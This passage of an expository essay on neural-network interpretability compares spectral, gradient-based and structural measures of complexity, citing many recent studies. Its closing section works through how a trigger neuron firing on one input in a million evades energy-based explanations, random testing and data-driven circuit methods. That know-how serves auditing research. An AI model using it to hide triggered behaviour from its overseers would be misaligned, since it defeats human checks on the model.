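Another difficulty with bits is that a gradient requires values between the bit strings, which the function does not supply, so G depends on how one chooses them. One natural choice is to insert real numbers into the Walsh formula. For the majority of three bits, this gives G the eigenvalues 1, 1/4 and 1/4, and the leading eigenvector is the all-ones direction, which matches the weights of the threshold unit. For parity, it makes G the identity matrix, although parity on bit strings depends only on the sum of the bits. The ReLU network for parity described earlier agrees with the Walsh formula on every bit string, but its gradient is always a multiple of the all-ones vector, so its G has rank one.

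### Input directions and trained weights

If a trained network stores the important input directions in its first layer, one could read them from the weights. In 2024 Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that after training, WᵀW is proportional to some power of G, where W is the first layer's weight matrix. They called this the neural feature ansatz and found that it holds approximately in many kinds of network.

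Tansley and colleagues prove this relation for networks without nonlinearities, where the power is 1/L for a network with L layers. It holds throughout an idealised form of training if adjacent layers start out balanced. If they do not, it holds in the limit when training includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. But the relation does not hold for every nonlinear network. In the example with two ReLU neurons, WᵀW is the identity matrix, which is not proportional to any power of G.

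*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) derives a different formula for WᵀW from the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero once training with weight decay has converged. The formula uses how each example's loss changes with the layer's input and is exact at convergence. The paper also constructs cases in which WᵀW is nearly uncorrelated with the prediction from G, but in practice the two often agree. On 120 tabular datasets, a kernel method had an average accuracy of 85.1 per cent with its inputs rescaled by G, 85.2 per cent with them rescaled by the matrix from the new formula, and 83.7 per cent without rescaling. On parities of two to four bits out of 50, both matrices identified the relevant bits.

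Even a perfect estimate of G does not reveal how the hidden layer is organised. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a very simple target, the linear function θ·x with θ of unit length. One pair of opposite ReLU neurons along θ can compute it, since ReLU(θ·x) − ReLU(−θ·x) = θ·x. Two pairs can also compute it exactly without any neuron pointing along θ. If unit vectors u and v lie on either side of θ, each 60 degrees away from it, then u + v = θ, so a pair along u and a pair along v add up to θ·x. In both networks G is θθᵀ, which has rank one. With four or more neurons there are infinitely many such solutions, and training that reached one of them would stay there, because the error is zero on every input.

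Ordinary training avoids unaligned solutions in this case. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent from small enough initial weights brings every neuron's weight vector close to the direction of θ or −θ before the outputs grow. This happened in all 60 of their test runs, which used 20 inputs and 4, 16 or 64 neurons. Aligned solutions also have the least total weight. It is still unknown whether the result holds for larger initial weights or more complicated targets, so for other networks one has to inspect the hidden layer.

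### What does a single hidden direction show?

We can treat the activations of a layer as the inputs to the rest of the network, and ask how many directions of that layer matter. Most networks with one output number compute it as w·h + b, where h is the vector of final hidden activations, so only one direction of the last hidden layer, w, matters, whatever function the network computes. Examples include a network with 166,000 neurons that multiplies 20 Gaussian inputs and a tree of gates that computes parity.

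The claim that a network computes something "through one direction" is therefore uninformative at the last layer. At the input it is a strong claim, because only a weighted sum comes before the direction. At layers in between, its strength depends on how much computation comes before the direction. The computation is compact if the part of the network before the single direction is small, whereas a single direction after a large part shows only that the computation is finished by then.

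The same holds for a language model that chooses between two answers. Its final layer scores each possible next token along a different direction, so the choice depends on the difference between the two answers' directions, which is also a single direction.

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, measured how many directions language models need at different depths to judge whether a conclusion follows from an if–then rule and a second premise. At a chosen layer, they kept the part of every activation that lies in a k-dimensional subspace and replaced the rest with an average taken from unrelated text. They trained the subspace so that this replacement changed the model's answers as little as possible, and repeated the procedure for different values of k.

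The number of directions needed fell with depth. Two directions out of 4,096 were enough at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, and one out of 3,840 was enough at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B. Keeping only these directions preserved the logical judgements, including those about made-up words and sentence patterns left out of the training, but badly impaired factual knowledge, working memory and arithmetic. When only these directions were removed, logical accuracy fell to about chance, while the other abilities and the prediction of ordinary text remained largely intact.

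The directions do more than separate the answer labels "1" and "2", because removing them did little harm to performance on factual questions that used the same labels. But the experiment leaves all earlier layers unchanged. Linear classifiers could detect from the activations whether an argument was valid, almost perfectly by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma. So at about the depth where one or two directions suffice, the model has largely computed whether the argument is valid, and the directions may only carry that result forward. Kean and Boix-Adsera describe their result as evidence of specialised machinery for logic. It is good evidence of a narrow channel, but the machinery that computes validity could still be large. The higher number of directions needed in earlier layers is consistent with this.

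Their results for late layers also illustrate the last-layer argument. When they kept only the two directions found for logic in Qwen, the model could again distinguish sentences from lists of made-up words at layer 26 and later, and its working memory recovered at layer 30. Near the output, quite different tasks pass through the same few directions.

Other work looks for directions that correspond to traits. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues took a model's average activations when it showed a trait, such as sycophancy, and subtracted its average activations when it did not. They projected activations onto the resulting direction to monitor how training changed the trait. But a difference of two averages is always a single direction, so the method cannot show that one direction is enough to capture the trait.

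The gradient outer product G can return several directions. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained recursive feature machines on the activations of language models to detect hallucinated, toxic or harmful text. They projected the activations onto the leading eigenvectors of G, then combined the projections from all layers. On one hallucination test with Llama-3.1-8B, this method was 93.8 per cent accurate, compared with 92.9 per cent for linear regression at both stages and 93.5 per cent for logistic regression. With only the best single layer, logistic regression was more accurate, at 92.8 per cent against 91.6. The gains on two other tests were smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. In these tests, nonlinear detectors were little better than linear ones, so the results give no strong reason to think that the concepts need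 many directions.

Some information needs more than one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and use it for questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The number of dimensions can also be much higher. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) combines the weights of attention heads in Llama-2-7b into transformations that extract either a word's meaning or its spelling from the activations. The transformations kept their performance when reduced to 256 dimensions, a small fraction of the model's 4,096.

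### Reading directions from the weights

Gradients describe how a network behaves on a particular set of inputs. For some layers we can find the important directions from the weights alone. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs for each hidden unit and multiplies them, with no other nonlinearity. Any chosen output of the layer is a sum of terms (w·x)(v·x), which we can write as xᵀBx with a symmetric matrix B. If B has eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors qᵢ, then

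xᵀBx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

The output is thus a sum of squared projections onto orthogonal directions, each weighted by its eigenvalue. If only a few eigenvalues are large, only those directions contribute much to the output.

For such an output, the gradient is 2Bx and the gradient outer product G is 4B², which does not preserve the signs of B's eigenvalues. For x₁x₂, B has eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which give the earlier formula for a product as a difference of two squares. G is the identity matrix, so it does not single out any direction. The weights can therefore break some ties that the gradients cannot, but not the tie in the sum of squares, where B is itself the identity.

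Michael Pearce and colleagues applied this in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2025). In image classifiers, a few eigenvectors accounted for most of each class's score, and those for handwritten digits looked like recognisable strokes. They also found low-rank structure in small language models. The method requires someone to choose an output direction first, and it covers only one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row produce polynomials of degree 4, whose coefficients form a tensor with four indices, and such a tensor generally cannot be decomposed into perpendicular directions.

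In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the local interaction basis, an attempt to find good axes for every layer of an ordinary network at once. The method discards directions in which the activations hardly vary or hardly affect the later layers. It then rotates the rest to match the singular vectors of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one layer's activations with respect to those of the layer before. The aim was for each new axis to interact with only a few axes of the next layer. In small networks trained on modular addition and image classification, the interactions were sparser than with principal components. In language models they remained dense, with no substantial improvement. Members of the same group then stopped looking for axes of the activations. Their attribution-based parameter decomposition, published in 2025, instead splits the weights into components,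 only a few of which the network needs for any one input. They demonstrated it on toy models.

A likely reason for the failure in language models is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents three features by unit vectors 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation vector projects to 1 on the first vector and −1/2 on each of the other two. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the next layer can read all three features correctly. If two features are active together, each reads as 1/2 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well when features are rarely active at the same time. Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn such arrangements in training, such as five features in two dimensions.

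No rotation can separate these features. A layer with n dimensions has only n perpendicular axes, so at most n features can each have their own axis, and the rest spread over several. Principal components do not help in the example, because three independent features of equal variance give the activations the same variance in every direction. If the later layers treat the three features alike, the gradient outer product does not single out a direction either, because it is a multiple of the identity, as it is for the sum of squares.

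Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders for this purpose, which do not require directions to be perpendicular. They learn more directions than there are dimensions and describe each activation vector with a few of them. Because these directions do not form an orthonormal basis, one can only count how many each activation uses.

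## What should count when judging whether a network is interpretable or complex?

People who call a network simple may mean that its outputs follow a short formula, or that it has few working parts. The table separates these two meanings using functions from earlier sections.

| | Compact network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse spectrum | Parity of 20 fair bits: one coefficient, 20 ReLU neurons in one hidden layer | Product of 20 standard Gaussian inputs: one coefficient, more than 166,000 neurons in one hidden layer for a mean squared error of 0.1 |
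| Diffuse spectrum | Inner product modulo 2 of two 60-bit strings: about 10³⁶ equal coefficients, about 120 threshold units in two hidden layers | The same inner product times a typical ±1 function of the second string: about 10³⁶ coefficients of equal size, more than a million threshold units |

In each row, the two functions have exactly the same energies, so an analyst who saw only the energies would have to reach the same conclusion about both. Inferring a small network from the single coefficient would be right for parity but wrong for the Gaussian product, which needs over 8,000 times as many neurons in one hidden layer. Inferring a large network from the 10³⁶ coefficients would be right for most functions with those energies but wrong for the inner product. Even the correct conclusions would be lucky, because the energies don't support them.

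The column headings also need qualifying, because a deeper network can multiply the 20 Gaussian inputs with far fewer neurons, and training won't necessarily find the small networks in the left-hand column.

All these mistakes concern the size of a network. For questions about what a network does, the spectrum is often the better evidence.

### Which inputs determine the output?

Suppose a bank wants to know which facts about an applicant determine whether its classifier approves a loan. The number of neurons in the classifier is irrelevant here, and so is their arrangement. Koriche and Bounia turn this question into one about energy. Choose a set K of inputs, draw a random input x, and then redraw every part of x outside K. The relevance error of K is the probability that the classifier's label changes. For labels of ±1 and independent inputs, they prove that

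relevance error of K = ½ × (1 − energy of the coefficients that involve only inputs in K),

where the constant term counts towards the energy. To see why, average the label over everything outside K. This removes every term of the expansion that involves an outside input and leaves the others unchanged. Once the inputs in K are fixed, the two labels are independent, so their product averages to the energy of the remaining terms. The product is 1 when the labels agree and −1 when they differ, which gives the formula.

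For the majority of three bits, the set {x₁, x₂} contains two coefficients of ½, so its energy is ½ and its relevance error is ¼. A direct count gives the same error. The two bits agree half the time, and then they determine the majority. Otherwise the third bit determines it, and redrawing that bit changes the label half the time. When an input can take more than two values, the individual coefficients depend on the choice of basis, but the energy in this formula does not.

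Koriche and Bounia trained networks with 100 hidden ReLU neurons on nine datasets with 8 to 20 yes-or-no inputs. Their spectral method looked for the best set of one to five inputs by querying each network. It found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for a greedy method that adds one input at a time. The difference was much larger for artificial classifiers that computed the parity of a few hidden bits. No bit in a parity helps on its own, so the greedy method has no basis for choosing which bit to add first. The greedy method found the right bits in 7 of 120 runs, while the spectral method found them in all 130.

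An explanation that uses only a few inputs can still be poor. For the network that judged tic-tac-toe boards, the best three squares were the centre and two corners, but their relevance error was 0.326, compared with 0.5 for guessing between two equally likely labels. The method also treats the nine squares as independent, so the error is averaged over boards that include some no game can produce. With about 60 inputs, the energy was spread so thinly that no small set of inputs could have lowered the error by more than the tolerance. The diffuse spectrum correctly indicated that no good explanation by a few inputs existed, although the output might still have depended on a single direction.

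### High frequencies and noisy explanations

A common way to explain an image classifier's output is to map the gradient, which indicates how strongly the score for a class would respond to a small change in each pixel. These maps often look like random grain, partly because differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency, and therefore its energy by the square of the frequency. If a wave with ten times the frequency of the rest has 1 per cent of a function's energy, it accounts for about half the energy of the gradient.

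Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, make a more general argument for images, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. They use ordinary Fourier frequencies instead of Walsh or Hermite coefficients. Their theorem links the high-frequency part of a classifier's spectrum to fine-grained variation across its gradient map. To test this, they trained otherwise identical networks with smoothed versions of the ReLU and measured the graininess of each map by its expected frequency, the average spatial frequency weighted by power. On three datasets, with ten random seeds each, the expected frequency rose on average as the activation approached the ordinary ReLU, which has a sharp corner.

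These networks had the same architecture, so counting neurons or connections could not have predicted the difference. This is good evidence that a property of the function can affect how easy a network is to explain. The usual remedy is to smooth the map, for instance by averaging it over noisy copies of the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that the smoothed map describes a different function from the one the network computes, so it is clearer partly because it leaves out things the network responds to.

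### Explaining outputs by combinations of words

Walsh coefficients can also describe how a language model responds to a single text. *SPEX* (2025) treats each word as a bit that is on if the word stays and off if a blank replaces it. The model's output, such as its score for a positive review, is then a function of these bits. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the effect of blanking "never" should depend on whether "fails" is present, so we expect a sizeable coefficient on the product of their bits.

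A text of 256 words has 2²⁵⁶ coefficients, but few of them seem to matter. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, queried a sentiment classifier on randomly blanked versions of film reviews with 256 to 512 words. They fitted an ensemble of decision trees to its outputs and calculated the coefficients of the trees. The largest 200 or so predicted the classifier's outputs about as well as the complete trees did. Across four datasets, which also included question answering and image captions, the explanations were about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than explanations that give each word a separate weight. (Faithfulness here is R², the share of the output's variance that an explanation accounts for.)

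They also needed only about a tenth as many queries as SPEX, because large coefficients tend to follow a pattern that decision trees learn easily. When a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller group left after removing any one word also has a large coefficient more than 80 per cent of the time, on average.

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) uses AND and OR terms instead. An AND term contributes to the output if all the words in a group are present, and an OR term contributes if at least one is. The researchers selected ten words or phrases from each prompt, or ten patches from each image, which gives 1,024 masked versions and about 2,000 possible terms. On average, between 10 and 79 terms had a noticeable effect, depending on the model. The 100 largest terms reproduced the outputs on all the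 masked versions with an R² of 0.997.

These descriptions of behaviour are short and accurate, but they contain almost no information about the size of the network. The number of noticeable terms stayed about the same across language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues see this stability as a sign that sparse interactions are a basic feature of what networks learn, but their theoretical argument supports a weaker conclusion. It assumes that the average output rises smoothly as more words become visible, and it does not depend on the architecture, so it would apply equally to any other system that behaves this way. They also say that the interactions belong to the network as a whole and not to particular neurons.

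The number of terms depends on the basis here as well. An AND of all ten words is a single term in Zhang and colleagues' basis, but it has 1,024 nonzero Walsh coefficients. A sparse list of interactions may also be hard for people to use. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) praises SPEX for working on any model without access to its internals, but notes a "persistent semantic gap". In a test on questions that combine facts from several documents, human annotators had marked individual words as relevant, whereas SPEX returns logical combinations.

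Butler and colleagues say their method identifies which combinations of inputs matter, not how the model computes with them. They also applied it to a model's internals by treating attention heads as the bits and switching heads off instead of blanking words. This let them remove more heads than they could with a method that scores each head separately. A spectrum can therefore describe a network's structure if the function's inputs are the network's own parts, but someone must first decide what those parts are.

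### Counting parts in sparse networks

A table of a network's outputs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while the network's weights are a description of fixed size. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled computer program. A programmer can work out what a program does on untried inputs because the code is far shorter than a list of its outputs. But the programmer first has to divide the program's memory into meaningful variables, and anyone who wants to understand a network has to do the same with its activations.

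Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made this easier by training transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, up to about 999 in every 1,000. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with a loss of at most 0.15. The nodes of a circuit are individual neurons, attention channels, and the channels through which layers read from and write to the residual stream, the running total that connects all the layers. Each edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. They removed a node by fixing its value at its average over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well.

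One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute this average, and the complete model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. Knowing the mechanism let them predict behaviour on inputs they had not used to find it. A spectrum does not support this kind of prediction, because its coefficients are averages over a fixed set of inputs.

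Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and they still needed about a day of work to understand each circuit. The size also depends on the choice of axes. One can usually rotate an ordinary transformer's residual stream and adjust the neighbouring weights without changing the outputs, but this changes how many weights are non-zero. Part of the 16-fold difference may therefore arise because sparse training aligns the computation with the axes they use for counting.

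A small circuit for one task can contain parts that also do other jobs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers have a describable role, far more than in ordinary models. But it notes that one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

### How long is the shortest description?

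A neuron-by-neuron description of a network is complete, but it may be much longer than necessary. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) uses this argument to support attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weights into components. The argument relies on the minimum description length principle, which says that the best description of data is the shortest.

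In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a later version of the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote most of its weight matrices as sums of rank-one matrices, each of which responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. They trained these pieces so that the model would use as few as possible at each position in a text. The model used 9,972 of the 38,912 pieces overall, and an average of 205 at each position.

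A short list of pieces for each input does not by itself establish a mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that one could invent a separate piece for every training example that produces the right output. Such a lookup table would reveal nothing about the network. They therefore require the output to stay the same when they remove any combination of unneeded pieces, including combinations chosen by an adversarial search to disrupt the output.

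The decomposition meets this requirement only in part. The KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of predictions) was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, but 40 after 320 steps. Even without an adversary, the model's predictions were noticeably worse when only the pieces that should matter were kept, and were about as good as the original model's after a tenth of its training. The figure of 205 is therefore the length of an approximate description.

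Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no principled measure of how simple a piece is. Rank is not enough, because eight separate circuits that start from the same neurons can add up to a single rank-one matrix. They add a penalty that encourages the method to split such combinations, but do not claim it is the best choice.

Other structural measures depend on a tolerance. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) defines an effective parameter count that ignores redundant parameters. It measures how quickly the set of weights that give nearly the same outputs shrinks as the tolerance for differences tightens. Suppose that changing one weight by w adds c²w² + w⁴ to the squared error, where c is small. At a loose tolerance, w⁴ dominates and the weight counts as half a parameter, but at a tight one, c²w² dominates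 and it counts as a whole parameter. How to choose the tolerance remains an open problem.

### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an explanation of a network helps to prove that the network works. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation is that the networks put most of their attention on the largest number and copy it. They then calculated guaranteed minimum accuracies using methods that relied on different amounts of this explanation.

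| How the proof treats the network | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it on every possible input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Separates attention, copying and the direct path, and checks each by brute force | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also uses the explanation of how these parts work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Separating the network into three parts makes the calculation about four million times shorter and weakens the proven bound by less than five percentage points. Using the rest of the explanation makes the calculation another 16 times shorter but weakens the bound by another 25 points. The weights contain small irregularities that the explanation does not cover. These hardly affect the output, but a proof that does not examine how they combine must assume the worst case.

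*Compact Proofs* provides two numbers for each explanation. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the tightness of the guarantee measures the explanation's accuracy, the shortness of the proof measures its simplicity, and improving one tends to worsen the other. Both numbers depend on how researchers divide the network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues acknowledged that the numbers also depend on how researchers turn their explanation into a calculation.

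### Can a function be simple in itself?

Structural measures all depend on a choice of parts or tolerance. Zach Furman (2026), replying to comments on the essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, argues that measures of the function alone don't avoid this problem. On the standard definition, called Kolmogorov complexity, a function is simple if some short program computes it, so any claim about its simplicity is a claim about programs.

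Furman distinguishes three levels: the parameters, the "effective program" they implement, and the function that this program computes. Two networks can compute the same function with different programs. Further training can then change the two networks differently, because the gradients with respect to their weights can differ even when their outputs and loss are the same.

The argument works well for spectral sparsity. Calling parity simple because it has one Walsh coefficient treats parity as a single step. If we treated AND as a single step instead, parity would need 2ⁿ terms. The argument is less convincing for noise sensitivity, whose definition does not involve programs or permitted steps. But low noise sensitivity is not enough for simplicity in Furman's sense. A function that outputs +1 except on an arbitrary one-millionth of its inputs has very low noise sensitivity, but by the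 same counting argument as for the inner product, most such functions of 60 bits need enormous networks.

Joe Carlsmith (2023), in the report *Scheming AIs*, separates several meanings that discussions of simplicity tend to mix up. Re-writing simplicity is the length of the program that results from rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Parameter simplicity is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. The product of 20 inputs takes one line of Python, but a network with one hidden layer needs a huge number of parameters to compute it. With trivial simplicity, "simpler" just means "more probable in advance", which would make the finding that random networks favour simple functions true by definition. Yang and Salman's results are informative because they measured simplicity by degree, separately from probability.

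Carlsmith declines to assume "simplicity realism", the view that all such measures track a single objective property. Switching programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, but it is often unclear whether the constant is small enough to ignore. The table at the start of this section is a problem for a strong version of realism, because it shows that either the number of coefficients or the number of neurons can be low while the other is high. The measures may agree better on the functions that networks usually compute. In experiments by Teney and colleagues, for example, three measures of the outputs of random networks correlated closely.

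### A behaviour with a millionth of the energy

Averages over inputs have a practical disadvantage for both kinds of measure. As we saw, the unit that detects when 20 fair bits are all on has an energy of only about one in a million, spread over 2²⁰ coefficients. Suppose a classifier uses this unit as a trigger, outputting −x₁ when the unit is active and x₁ otherwise, where x₁ is another bit.

The coefficient of x₁ is 1 − 2⁻¹⁹, and the other coefficients together hold about four millionths of the energy. If we keep the largest coefficients until we have 99.999 per cent of the energy, we keep only x₁. By Koriche and Bounia's formula, the set {x₁} has a relevance error of about two in a million. The explanation "the output is x₁" is therefore almost perfect on average, but it leaves out a behaviour that a single neuron controls.

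Even a trigger with a large effect would contribute little energy. If the trigger added a number A to a continuous output with a variance of 1, A would have to be about 100 for the trigger to contribute 1 per cent as much energy as the rest.

Collecting more data is an inefficient way to find the trigger in the spectrum. The trigger's coefficients are about two millionths in size, and estimating even one of them to that accuracy takes hundreds of billions of random inputs. Looking for the trigger in the outputs takes far fewer inputs, because it occurs about once in a million, but a test on 10,000 random inputs would still have only a 1 per cent chance of including it.

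Someone who reads the weights can find the neuron without waiting for it to fire. But many structural methods also rely on data, and they can miss it too. If the trigger is absent from the task data, Gao and colleagues' method can fix this neuron at its average value, almost zero, without affecting the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece of the weights as in use if its average importance, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above one millionth. A piece that mattered only when the trigger occurred would average 0.95 millionths, just below this limit. A proof of 99.9 per cent accuracy on random inputs also allows for errors on a thousand such triggers.

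Changing the input distribution makes the trigger visible. If each of the 20 bits is on with probability 0.97, they are all on in 54 per cent of cases, and the coefficient of x₁ falls from almost 1 to −0.09. But the analyst needs to suspect that the behaviour depends on all these bits being on in order to choose this distribution.

### What evidence does each claim need?

A claim about a network's behaviour needs a stated input distribution, a measure of error and a test on fresh inputs. Testing the claim requires access only to the network's outputs, and a sparse list of coefficients can be excellent evidence for it. If rare inputs matter, the claim also needs a separate test or proof for them, because the average error can be small even when the error on rare inputs is large.

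Showing that a small network exists requires a construction that specifies the permitted units, the number of layers and the accuracy. If a few low-degree coefficients describe a function of bits, they provide such a construction. A low-rank gradient outer product shows that a function depends on few input directions, but computing the function from those directions may still take many neurons. To rule out a small network, we need a lower bound on network size, such as one from symmetric rank or noise sensitivity.

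A claim about the mechanism of a particular network needs evidence from inside that network. He, Wu and colleagues showed that systems with different internal organisation can match so exactly that no amount of input–output data distinguishes them. Sun and Toneva (2026) give a less extreme example in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct order, and two look for duplicates by counting. For each algorithm they built 100 transformers with different weights and architectures, all at least 96 per cent accurate.

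They then compared the transformers' hidden activations, using a score between 0 and 1 that is high when the activations do not distinguish the networks' algorithms. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. They also compared two families of language models on completing a sentence with the right name, a task other researchers had already analysed in both families. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

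Such comparisons, like interventions on hidden units, support a claim about mechanism only at a stated level of detail. Sun and Toneva argue that "the same algorithm" has no useful definition unless that level is specified. For example, a network that sorts numbers in ascending order and one that sorts them in descending order use different procedures if the claim covers each step, but the same procedure if it only distinguishes sorting from counting.
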